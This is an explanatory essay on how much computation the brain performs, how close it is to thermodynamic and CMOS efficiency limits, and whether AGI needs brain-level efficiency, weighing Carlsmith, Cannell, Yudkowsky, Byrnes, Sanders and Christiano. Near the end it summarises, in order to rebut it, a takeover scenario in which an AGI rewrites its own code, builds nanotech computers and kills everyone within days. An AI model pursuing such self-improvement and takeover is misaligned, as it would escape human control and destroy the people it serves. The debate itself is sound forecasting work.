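The high estimate of 100 FLOP includes details that a single addition leaves out. After a spike, the flow of ions rises and fades over several milliseconds, and one researcher budgets 40 FLOP for modelling this. Synapses also release neurotransmitters somewhat randomly. The rest is a margin for mechanisms that neuroscientists don't yet understand.

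A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to update every neuron each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. The simplest common models need 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, or around 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the flow of ions in detail, needs about 1.2 million per neuron, or roughly 10¹⁷ in total. Both totals fall within Carlsmith's range.

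Two other possibilities would raise the total. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each update could take several operations. Researchers have trained deep neural networks to predict the output of individual neurons, and some of these networks use 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for one cell. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith suspects that the networks are larger than necessary but accepts that they may capture something that simpler models miss.

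He doubts that other processes add much. Learning could take another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which leaves the total in the same range. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons and probably help process information. But one estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that neurons do most of the processing.

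### Other ways to estimate the total

Researchers can also start from a task that computers already perform about as well as part of the brain. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures per second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith supposes that 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity goes to this kind of recognition, and that a classifier as good as a person in every respect would need 100 times more computation. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Other plausible assumptions give from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

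Carlsmith admits he largely made up these inputs. He compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a question that may have no sensible answer. The result is still weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low.

The research group AI Impacts instead estimated how many signals pass between neurons each second, then applied the ratio of computation to communication found in existing computers. This gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but it assumes that the ratio is similar in brains. Carlsmith did not check this estimate in detail.

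Landauer's limit gives a rough upper bound on the brain's computation. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. That is enough for about 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second if each erases only 8 bits, or about 10¹⁹ if each uses a present-day multiplier design. Anders Sandberg published a bound of 1.6 × 10²² erasures per second, but his figure for the energy per bit is less than half the correct value. His figure matches what the formula gives with a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one.

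The bound isn't strict, because a brain could in principle compute without erasing bits. Carlsmith discussed it with experts including the physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, and several thought that a computer would need far fewer FLOP to match the brain than the number of bits the brain erases, probably by several orders of magnitude. If so, the brain works far above Landauer's limit. Michael Frank was less sure, because he thought some of the brain's processes might be nearly reversible and contribute to its computation.

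Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts less than a 10 percent chance on needing more than 10²¹. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) similarly estimates that a brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 years, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

### Why FLOP is a loose unit for neurons

The brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so there is no single correct number of them that matches what it does. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer could work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job, but a better design might need fewer, and the number wouldn't be a count of anything in the steel bridge.

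The number of spikes that equals one FLOP also depends on the task. A person multiplying two 32-bit numbers in their head uses an enormous number of spikes to do what a computer does in one FLOP. Recognising a predator is a fairer test, because evolution shaped the brain for it.

Carlsmith's figure is therefore an estimate of how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does. If better software could do the same work with a tenth of the operations, the brain's efficiency in FLOP/J would be a tenth as high, and chips would be ten times closer to matching it.

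His figure also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can reach it quickly. A synapse stores its weight where the brain uses it, whereas a chip has to fetch the weight from elsewhere. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that one 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. So an operation in the brain includes some of the work that a chip's FLOP figure leaves out.

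### The brain's energy budget

The human brain uses about 20 watts, although Cannell assumes 10. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, its efficiency is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J at 20 watts and 10¹⁴ FLOP/J at 10 watts.

Much of this energy keeps the brain ready to signal. Neurons constantly pump ions across their membranes to maintain a resting voltage, so that they can spike when needed. Carlsmith reports Lennie's estimate that this takes 28 percent of the cortex's energy, and that maintaining the resting voltage of glia takes about 10 percent. Spikes use 13 percent, and restoring the ions moved by signalling uses another 13 percent.

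*Communication Consumes 35 Times More Energy Than Computation in the Human Cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that the cortex spends about 0.1 watts on computation, which is the combining of signals within neurons, and about 3.5 watts on communication, which includes spikes and the release of neurotransmitters. Like a modern chip, the cortex spends most of its signalling energy on moving information.

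A fair comparison with a chip divides the brain's operations by its total power of 20 watts, because a chip's rated power includes its wires, memory and leakage. Dividing by only 0.1 watts of that total would make the brain look about 200 times more efficient.

### Yudkowsky's half a million

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, argued in 2021 that an AGI could be far more efficient than a brain. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. Yudkowsky points out that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of axon and dendrite (the branches that receive signals) before it can fire again. He concludes that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature".

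He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the protein that makes the cell's chemical fuel, which may be close to 100 percent efficient. Evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine ATP synthase but much less time to refine large brains.

Other researchers have found large gaps. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy, which they took to be roughly kT per bit. Levy and Calvert put the gap for a neuron's computation at a factor of about 10⁸.

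### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell thinks the ion pumping is necessary. He estimates the minimum energy a conventional machine would need for the brain's wiring and synapses, then compares the total with the brain's 10 watts.

For the wiring, he multiplies the total length of axons and dendrites by an average data rate of 10 bits per second and by the energy per bit from his tile model. The result is about 1 watt, which implies roughly a million kilometres of wiring. He reports that estimates of the energy the brain actually uses for signalling are within a factor of ten of this figure.

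One watt is too high to be the minimum, even for conventional wires. Nvidia's charge-recycling wires use as little as 6.5 fJ per bit per millimetre, compared with the 100 fJ that Cannell assumes. If a machine could carry all the brain's traffic on such wires, it would use less than 0.1 watts to do so. The assumed data rate may also be too high. A neuron that fires once per second can convey about 11 bits per second if the timing of each spike matters to the millisecond, but at Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second it can convey only about 2.

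Cannell's argument about synapses concerns noise. A synapse works with analog signals, which represent a number by the amount of charge that flows. Every ion behaves partly at random, so the total varies from one spike to the next. He reasons as follows:

1. If N charge carriers take part, random variation changes the total by roughly √N.
2. The signal therefore has only about √N levels that a neuron can tell apart.
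3. A precision of b bits requires 2ᵇ levels, so N must be about 4ᵇ.
4. For 8 bits, N is 65,536, which Cannell rounds to 100,000.
5. Each carrier needs about 0.1 eV, so one 8-bit operation takes roughly 6,600 eV.

At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, this comes to a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell adds that the number of ions crossing the membrane at a typical synapse roughly matches his calculation. With the wiring included, the minimum is 1 to 2 watts, so a brain that uses 10 watts would be within a factor of 10 of it.

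The noise calculation answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. He had asked in a comment how a synapse that moves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules for one spike could be anywhere near an efficiency limit. Cannell replied that in each event the synapse reads a weight, multiplies and adds, and then updates the weight. Yudkowsky answered that this still didn't explain why the synapse needed 10,000-fold redundancy. The calculation explains the redundancy, provided that the synapse has to be both analog and precise.

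Neither condition is certain. A 5-bit operation needs only about 1,000 carriers and 100 eV, because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of carriers. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse at around 5 bits, but he responds that the most precise synapses dominate the total energy because they use so much more. They raise the average less than he suggests. If a tenth of synapses worked at 8 bits and the rest at 5, the average minimum would be about 750 eV, or roughly a ninth of his figure.

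Levy and Calvert's audit also fits poorly with the upper end of Cannell's estimate. They find that the cortex uses only 0.1 watts for computation, but Cannell's estimate of the minimum power synapses need goes up to 1 watt. The two estimates divide the brain's activity differently, but they agree better if synapses perform fewer or less precise operations than Cannell's upper figure assumes.

### Digital arithmetic as an alternative

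DaemonicSigil's more basic objection, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, is that nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply with analog signals. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits. At 0.02 eV per bit, that takes 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less than the analog method. Even if the brain turned out to need the randomness of its synapses, that wouldn't justify the extra energy, because a machine can take random bits from its surroundings and even gain a little energy by doing so.

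Cannell replied that this ignores the energy needed for a reliable bit, as well as a real multiplier's circuits and wires. He is right that no conventional machine could approach 0.32 eV, but digital circuits could still use less energy than his analog synapse. An 8-bit multiplier would have about 1,800 transistors, if scaled up from the 4-bit circuit in Ho and colleagues' model. If a tenth of them switch for each multiplication and each switch uses 1.5 eV, the multiplication takes around 270 eV, about 1/24 of what his analog synapse would use.

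Wires and control circuits raise that figure considerably. The CMOS ceiling allows for both, and at 8 bits it is about 5,300 eV per operation. Cannell's estimate for an analog synapse is therefore close to what Ho and colleagues expect from the best digital chips. The match is partly luck, since the ceiling could easily be five times higher or lower. Still, two very different calculations give a practical minimum of several thousand electronvolts for an 8-bit operation.

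### Which disagreements are about facts

At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 20 watts, the brain uses about 125,000 eV per operation. The table compares this with each of the proposed minimums.

| Minimum for one 8-bit operation | Energy | Brain's energy use relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit for erasing 16 bits | 0.32 eV | 390,000 times |
| Analog synapse, by Cannell's calculation | 6,600 eV | 19 times |
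| Digital chip at the CMOS ceiling | 5,300 eV | 24 times |

The same brain is therefore about half a million times above the thermodynamic limit, as Yudkowsky claimed, and roughly one order of magnitude above the conventional one, as Cannell claimed. Most of their dispute is about which limit matters. Even if they agreed on every fact about neurons, that choice could make their figures differ by a factor of 20,000.

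Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional machines. His evidence is that Yudkowsky blamed the inefficiency on pumping ions along axons, which Cannell considers irrelevant to a comparison with an exotic reversible or superconducting computer. He also points out that Yudkowsky's wider argument needs biology to be inefficient in practice. That is a fair criticism of how Yudkowsky used the number, because a half-million-fold gap shows that physics permits a far better machine, not that chipmakers could build one from CMOS. But Yudkowsky wrote "thermodynamic limit", and his figure is about right for that limit.

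The remaining disagreements are factual, and better evidence could settle them. Neuroscientists could measure how precise synapses are and how often they operate. Engineers could find out how little energy dense wires and digital multipliers can use. These facts determine whether the brain uses 10 or 1,000 times the conventional minimum energy, but no plausible answer would bring it close to Landauer's limit.

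Cannell also limits his claim to machines of the brain's size. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that the brain is probably 10 times wider than it needs to be, and at most 100 times. A smaller machine would have shorter wires and use less energy. He argues that heat keeps the brain large, since 10 watts leaving through a surface of 0.01 square metres would nearly boil the blood if the body didn't cool it.

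But a sphere with the brain's volume of about one litre has a surface area of 0.048 square metres, and for that area the same calculation gives a temperature well below freezing. A machine a tenth as wide, using the same power, would give off about 2 watts per square centimetre, around a fortieth of the figure for an H100. Cooling may have limited how compact a brain could evolve to be, but it wouldn't stop engineers from building something smaller.

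### Brain, chip and ceiling compared

The table compares the brain's energy efficiency with that of the H100, 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J for FP16, and with the central estimates of the CMOS ceiling, 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J for FP16 and 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J for FP4. The table uses 20 watts for the brain's power consumption; at 10 watts, the brain's efficiency would be twice as high.

| Brain computation | Brain efficiency | H100 to brain parity | Brain to FP16 ceiling | Brain to FP4 ceiling |
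|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J | Already 2.8 times ahead | 580-fold | 9,400-fold |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J | 36-fold | 6-fold | 94-fold |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J | 3,600-fold | Ceiling 17 times too low | Ceiling 6 percent too low |

If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP per second, chips passed its efficiency some time ago and can still improve by a factor of hundreds or thousands. If it performs 10¹⁷, FP16 chips would fall short of its efficiency by a factor of more than three even if their ceiling were five times higher than the central estimate. FP4 chips would come within 6 percent of the brain's efficiency at the central estimate, a gap well within that estimate's margin of error, but only at the limit of CMOS progress.

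The middle row depends heavily on the number format. Carlsmith had 8-bit operations in mind, which puts the brain 24-fold below the ceiling. Nvidia's Rubin chip is also closer to the brain's efficiency at 8 bits than the H100 is in the table. Based on AgentWiki's tentative power figures, Rubin would need to become 5 to 7 times more efficient at 8 bits to match a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At FP4 it would need to become about 3 times more efficient, though a 4-bit operation may not be precise enough to represent what a synapse does.

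However, most AI chips would be much further from parity with the brain than their peak efficiency suggests if they ran a brain-like network. Carlsmith counts an operation only when a spike arrives, and at one spike per second a synapse is idle for almost every millisecond. Most AI chips would still do the multiplication for an idle synapse, because they multiply even when one of the numbers is zero. The chipmaker Cerebras estimates that this wastes 50 to 98 percent of the multiplications in deep learning.

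By Cannell's own figures, the brain is somewhat further from the ceiling than he claims. His 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second at 10 watts amount to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, which is 12 to 120 times below the 8-bit CMOS ceiling. He favours the higher count because the brain already needs about 1 watt for wiring, so it could perform more operations with little extra energy. But he is assuming that evolution used this opportunity, which is part of the efficiency he wants to prove.

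He also argues that chips are nearing the end of miniaturisation while the brain is still ahead, which wouldn't happen if the brain were a million times less efficient than the best conventional machine. This is good evidence against a gap that large for CMOS, but it doesn't distinguish a tenfold gap from a hundredfold one. It also assumes that the brain is ahead, which depends on how many operations its synapses perform.

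## Whether AGI requires brain-level energy efficiency

Cannell's first premise is that AGI becomes feasible when chips perform as many operations per joule as the brain. If AGI can run on less efficient chips, it could arrive long before chips match the brain's efficiency, however close the brain is to the CMOS ceiling. The premise is hard to test because hardware can match the brain by several measures, and chips do so at very different times depending on the measure.

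### Four measures of parity

The definition of AGI refers only to capability, meaning whether a machine can do the work at all. Cannell's premise uses a different measure, operations per joule, which improves only when engineers build better chips. Operations per second can also rise when a device draws more power or a buyer adds a second device. Cost per unit of work, which compares the price of an hour of machine labour with a wage, depends on chip prices, electricity prices and software.

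Nvidia's H100 shows how far the hardware measures can diverge. The table is based on the assumption that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts. It also includes memory, using Cannell's figure of 10¹⁵ bits for the brain's connection strengths.

| | Brain | One H100 | H100 compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ | About equal |
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 36 times lower |
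| Memory | 10¹⁵ bits | 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits | About 1,600 times lower |

One H100 can therefore do arithmetic as fast as the brain does by this estimate, but it uses 36 times as much energy and can hold less than a thousandth of the network. Storing all the connection strengths would take about 1,600 H100s. Together they would draw 1.1 megawatts and could do enough arithmetic to run about 1,600 copies of the network at brain speed.

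The H100 went on sale in 2022. If matching the brain's operations per second is enough for AGI, the hardware has been available since then and only the software has been missing.

### Inefficient software on many chips

Steven Byrnes objected in a comment on *Brain Efficiency* that the first algorithms with brain-like capabilities may be far less efficient than the brain, because developers will be willing to run them on large banks of GPUs that draw hundreds of kilowatts. A cluster drawing 100 kilowatts uses as much power as 5,000 brains.

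Cannell largely agreed, replying that the obstacle to AGI was a lack of knowledge about algorithms. He added that, at his estimate of 1 kilowatt per agent, an AGI would be 100 times less efficient than a brain but only 10 times less efficient than a whole human body.

With this reply, Cannell gives up the strict premise that AGI requires brain-level energy efficiency. If AGI can run on chips 100 times less efficient than the brain, it doesn't have to wait for chips to match the brain in operations per joule. Cannell can still say that AGI will arrive near the end of Moore's Law, because he thinks GPUs are within one or two orders of magnitude of their limit. But that conclusion now depends on how close chips are to their limit, and the date of AGI depends on when researchers find the right algorithms.

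Those algorithms might also need fewer operations than the brain does. Byrnes gives the example of an image-processing method that takes 1,000 sequential steps but far less computation overall. Each step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so a brain would need 10 seconds to recognise one image this way, and evolution would never have selected the method. A chip performs simple steps about a million times faster, so it could easily use it.

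Cannell thinks such shortcuts are unlikely. He argues that evolution came close to the best possible design on other measures of efficiency, and that deep learning arrived at algorithms similar to the brain's after researchers tried many alternatives. Byrnes considers this only weak evidence that nobody will find something much better than both. Cannell concedes that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks that became useful only recently, such as multiplying large numbers. This concession extends to much of the work an AGI would be paid for, including programming and accounting, because that work is also too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain to do it.

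Better software cut the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard 44-fold in seven years, according to an OpenAI study cited by a commenter on *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a LessWrong article from around 2020. If the energy efficiency of chips doubles every 2.7 years, it improves only about sixfold in the same period. Image classification may have improved unusually fast, but the comparison shows that capability can rise much faster than operations per joule.

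### Birds and aircraft

Another commenter on Cannell's essay compared brains with birds. Birds fly a long way per calorie because food was scarce while they evolved. Aircraft use far more energy, but jet fuel is cheap, and passengers care more about travel time. Aircraft therefore became useful without matching a bird's efficiency, and they soon flew faster than birds.

The commenter argues more broadly that efficiency is always output divided by some input. The brain may get nearly as much thinking as possible from each calorie, while AI developers want as much as possible from each dollar or hour. The brain had to fit into a body that found its own food and shed its own heat. A computer's owner can buy another 200 watts for almost nothing, and adding a second GPU is far easier than adding brain tissue to a person.

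The analogy with flight is good evidence that a machine can outperform an animal without matching its energy efficiency, but it doesn't show that hardware is unimportant. Powered flight had to wait for engines that produced enough power for their weight, and AGI could similarly have to wait for hardware that provides enough memory or computation at a price someone will pay.

### The electricity bill

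An AGI that used 1,000 times as much power as a 20-watt brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, set in 2009. Byrnes made the same comparison with his local minimum wage and concluded that an energy gap of this size hardly matters.

The table shows how large the gap could become before electricity alone cost as much as a worker.

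| Power compared with the brain | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 1 kW | $0.10 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $2 |
| 3,600 times | 72.5 kW | $7.25 |
| 12,500 times | 250 kW | $25 |
| 55,000 times | 1.1 MW | $110 |

The first row is Cannell's estimate for one agent. The last row is the cluster of 1,600 H100s needed to hold a brain-sized network, running only one copy. Cannell's low figure therefore depends on running about a thousand copies together. A company with enough work for a thousand agents could run them at 1 kilowatt each, but a company that wanted only one agent would need nearly as much power as it would for all thousand.

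Chips cost much more than electricity. Cannell estimated in 2022 that an enterprise GPU rented for about $20,000 a year, or roughly $2.30 an hour. The 1,000-fold machine's 20 kilowatts could power about 29 H100s, which would cost about $65 an hour at that price. The machine would then be cheaper than a surgeon but more expensive than most other workers, even though its electricity cost only $2 an hour. Byrnes is right that the electricity is affordable, but the chips could still make the machine too expensive. Better energy efficiency would help only if it also meant buying fewer chips.

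Machines that carry their own power are an exception, and Cannell considers efficiency very important for robots. A 20-kilowatt computer would drain a 75-kilowatt-hour electric car battery in under four hours, even if the robot used no energy to move. The robot could instead send its data to a computer elsewhere if its task could tolerate the delay.

### Cannell's reply on cost and numbers

In his replies, Cannell estimated that power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year for each agent, which implies a price of about 23 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting GPUs, with power included, would bring the total to about $5,000 for consumer models and at least $20,000 for enterprise ones. At those prices, he thought agents would have little or no advantage over people in low-paid physical work, and perhaps a tenfold advantage in programming and research. He also expected GPU prices to rise sharply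 as soon as AGI existed, because everyone would want to run it.

When a commenter objected that $2,000 a year is nothing for an AGI, Cannell accepted that energy would probably not be a tight constraint on the first ones, and compared an agent's energy cost with human wages. In *Brain Efficiency*, he says that workers cost four or five orders of magnitude more than the energy they use. That is about right for wages of $10 to $100 an hour and the 10 watts he assigns to the brain, which would cost a tenth of a cent an hour. For the whole body's 100 watts, the gap is an order of magnitude smaller.

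Cannell also claims that energy limits how many AGIs can run at once. He puts the world's power production at under 5 terawatts, which could run at most 250 million AGIs at 20 kilowatts each, or 5 billion at 1 kilowatt. If better chips and software cut the power each AGI needs to 10 watts, he thinks the world could support up to a trillion. Low efficiency therefore limits the number of AGIs, and power supply could slow the growth in that number, but neither prevents someone from building the first AGI.

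He also expects energy to become a larger share of the cost. If progress in chipmaking slows, chips stay useful for longer, so their owners can spread the purchase price over more years while the yearly electricity bill stays the same. This is plausible, but it describes a market after chips have stopped improving quickly.

### Computation needed for training

Developers must train an AGI before running it, and training could need much more computation. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ over 30 years. H100s at peak speed would use about 200,000 kilowatt-hours for that much computation, or $20,000 of electricity. A human brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in that time, and that much electricity would cost about $530.

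AI developers have already trained models with more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime. Published estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 20 human lifetimes. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, or 500 lifetimes. Even if the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, Grok 4's training used about five lifetimes of computation.

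Cannell estimated that training a brain-sized network would take 1,000 GPUs about a month and cost about $1 million. A thousand copies of the network would each run for a month at human speed and share what they learned, for a total of about 83 years of experience. The estimate assumes that researchers know how to make a network learn as efficiently as a person, and that a thousand separate months are as useful as one long life. It also doesn't account for the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with.

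Language models learn much less from each word than people do. Cannell estimates that an older person has taken in about 10 billion words, while GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion. Extrapolating from the GPT models, he thought matching a human would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person encounters, and a network with a little over 10¹⁴ adjustable weights. Training a language model takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word). With 10¹⁴ of each, the total is 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 60,000 lifetimes, or 120 times the estimate for Grok 4.

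On H100s at peak speed, the electricity for that training run would cost about $1.2 billion, while renting the chips at Cannell's enterprise price would cost about $39 billion. More efficient chips would make such a run much easier to power. Better learning algorithms could save more, since a method that learned from words as well as people do would shrink the run by a factor of at least 1,000.

An earlier forecast based on energy costs was wrong. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* calculated that the chips of 2020 used about 1,200 times the Landauer limit per transistor switch and could reach the limit in 10 to 20 years. After that, AI would need better algorithms to keep improving at the same rate. The paper predicted that a computer at the limit could train GPT-4 and perhaps GPT-5. OpenAI released both by August 2025, using chips still far from the limit.

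Developers could scale up by buying more chips, without waiting for more efficient ones, because energy was a small part of the cost. In the article's own example, electricity accounts for about $350,000 of the $5 million spent on computation to train GPT-3, or 7 percent. Even that is probably too high, because the calculation uses the GPU's speed for 64-bit numbers, while developers train networks with shorter ones.

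### The argument that AGI will cost too much

A much higher estimate of the necessary computation would change these conclusions. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argue that machines are unlikely to become cheap enough by then. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so even a superhuman AGI would not count if it cost more than human labor.

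"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" divides the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones succeed. It gives a 60 percent chance that researchers find suitable algorithms by 2043, and a 40 percent chance that they find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do. The least likely step, at 16 percent, is running AGI equivalent to one human for less than $25 an hour. The other steps include building cheap robots, producing enough chips and power, and avoiding disruption by events such as war. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

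The 16 percent comes from a high estimate of the brain's computation. According to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated the paper with Sanders, the estimate counts 1 million to 10 million FLOP each time a signal crosses a synapse, or 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough. The table shows the electricity bill under each estimate, first for H100s at their peak efficiency and then for chips at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the FP16 ceiling.

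| FLOP per second for one human equivalent | H100s needed | Electricity per hour, H100s | Electricity per hour, at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $0.07 | Less than $0.01 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $7 | $0.03 |
| 10²⁰ | 100,000 | $7,100 | $35 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | $71,000 | $345 |

If AGI needs 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the electricity would cost more than $25 an hour even on the best chips that CMOS is likely to allow. Renting the 100,000 H100s needed, at $2.30 each, would cost $230,000 an hour, about 9,000 times the $25 target. Energy efficiency would then be a serious obstacle to affordable AGI, and better software would have to make up much of the difference. If AGI needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, today's chips meet the target easily, provided that enough copies share the memory. Electricity for H100s reaches $25 an hour at about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so whether energy prevents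 affordable AGI depends mainly on whether AGI needs more or less than that.

Christiano argues that existing AI contradicts the high estimate. If the estimate were right, matching the human visual cortex would take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI systems match people on many measurable perception tasks. The estimate would also mean that GPT-3 should behave like a brain with about 1,000 neurons. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer don't believe this about GPT-3, and don't think a machine has to simulate neurons precisely to be equally useful. That answer weakens their case for the cost step, because the high estimate is based on the computation needed to model a neuron in detail.

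Sanders and Christiano also disagreed about self-driving cars. Sanders cites them as a problem that has taken much longer than engineers expected, and says that cars learn slowly because real-world driving is expensive and simulations are imperfect. Christiano replied that, as he read the paper, it gave less than a 15 percent chance that AI could match a brain by 2043 even with 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. If driving takes a tenth of a brain's computation, that corresponds to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for a car, but cars in 2023 used about 10¹⁴. On those numbers nobody should have expected them to work, so their failure was no evidence about how hard the other steps would be. Driverless taxis have since started carrying passengers in several US cities, which is evidence against odds that low unless their computers are about 100 times faster than Christiano's 2023 figure.

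Christiano also compared the estimate with the Landauer limit. If each FP16 operation erases at least 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations per second need at least 5 watts, a quarter of the brain's 20 watts. At 10²¹ they would need at least 48 watts, more than the whole brain uses. Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer don't think brains work at the Landauer limit. The estimate and his answer can both be right only if a chip needs far more operations than the brain does for the same task. Poor software could make that true, but the estimate would then depend on the software, which could improve.

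He objected that multiplying the steps' probabilities treats each step as a separate requirement, when success in one can make up for a shortfall in another. For example, if five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, all five will be above average only 1 time in 32, but their sum will be above its average half the time. Very good algorithms could likewise compensate for expensive chips. Sanders replied that each probability already assumes success in the earlier steps. Christiano thought this didn't answer the objection, because the goal can still be reached when one step falls short.

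A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* added that if the world were on course for AGI by 2043, very capable AI would probably already exist in 2030 or 2035 and be speeding up research. Sanders agreed that AI could speed up progress enormously if it did AI research more cheaply than people do, though the effect would depend on how much it cost. He expects the first AGIs to be "expensive and uneven".

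The forecast of less than 1 percent doesn't depend on chip costs alone, because even if the cost step were certain, the probabilities of the other nine steps would multiply to 2.5 percent. The paper therefore gives little support to the view that AGI requires brain-level efficiency. It argues that cheap AGI requires many steps, and Sanders's description of early AGIs allows for them to be capable well before they are cheap.

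### AI systems in 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 do difficult intellectual work on chips that are less energy-efficient than the brain, assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model, run with the foundation's standard software, scored 62.7 percent on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve.

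People disagree about whether any of these systems is an AGI. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is one, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the label. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful research tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

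At the central estimate of the brain's computation, Cannell's premise is false if Astra counts as AGI. If Astra doesn't count, the premise could still be true, but the systems have gained most of their abilities without brain-level efficiency, and it isn't clear how more operations per joule would give them the rest. If the brain performs only 10¹³ operations per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the H100 is already more efficient than the brain. The systems would then not be evidence against the premise, but hardware would also no longer be a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

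## The case for further hardware gains after brain parity

If the first AGI runs on chips far below the CMOS ceiling, engineers will be able to improve those chips afterwards. Some writers expect AI systems to do much of that work and to benefit from it quickly. Their argument has four steps:

1. When AGI appears, chips are still well below the best efficiency they could reach.
2. AI systems speed up the research that closes the gap.
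3. The better chips arrive soon enough to affect how AI develops.
4. The extra computation makes AI more capable.

At the central estimates, the brain is about 24-fold below the CMOS ceiling for 8-bit operations, and an H100 is about 200-fold below the ceiling for FP16. So there is probably some room for improvement, but far less than a factor of a million. An argument for a hard takeoff requires these gains within days or months, while a forecast of much better AI within a decade leaves time to build new factories.

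### Cannell's argument against a sudden takeoff

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell uses the brain's efficiency to argue against a scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky. In this scenario, a team builds an AGI slightly smarter than people. It rewrites its own code, and each version is better at designing the next. Once software gains run out, it uses nanotechnology (tiny machines that assemble matter molecule by molecule) to build much better computers. It becomes orders of magnitude more capable than humanity and kills everyone within days or hours.

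Cannell replies that such a rise has to come from better software, better hardware or more resources. His follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, expresses this as a limit:

**intelligence ≤ intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules**

A second limit replaces joules with dollars, and the lower of the two limits applies. Cannell estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the conventional limit, so he thinks gains in FLOP per joule can contribute little to the rise. He says he would agree more with Yudkowsky if nanotechnology could easily produce computers six orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain using similar energy, space and materials.

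He expects machines to become much smarter than people, mainly because they will run faster and use more power. He forecasts smooth but dramatic growth that peaks around 2048.

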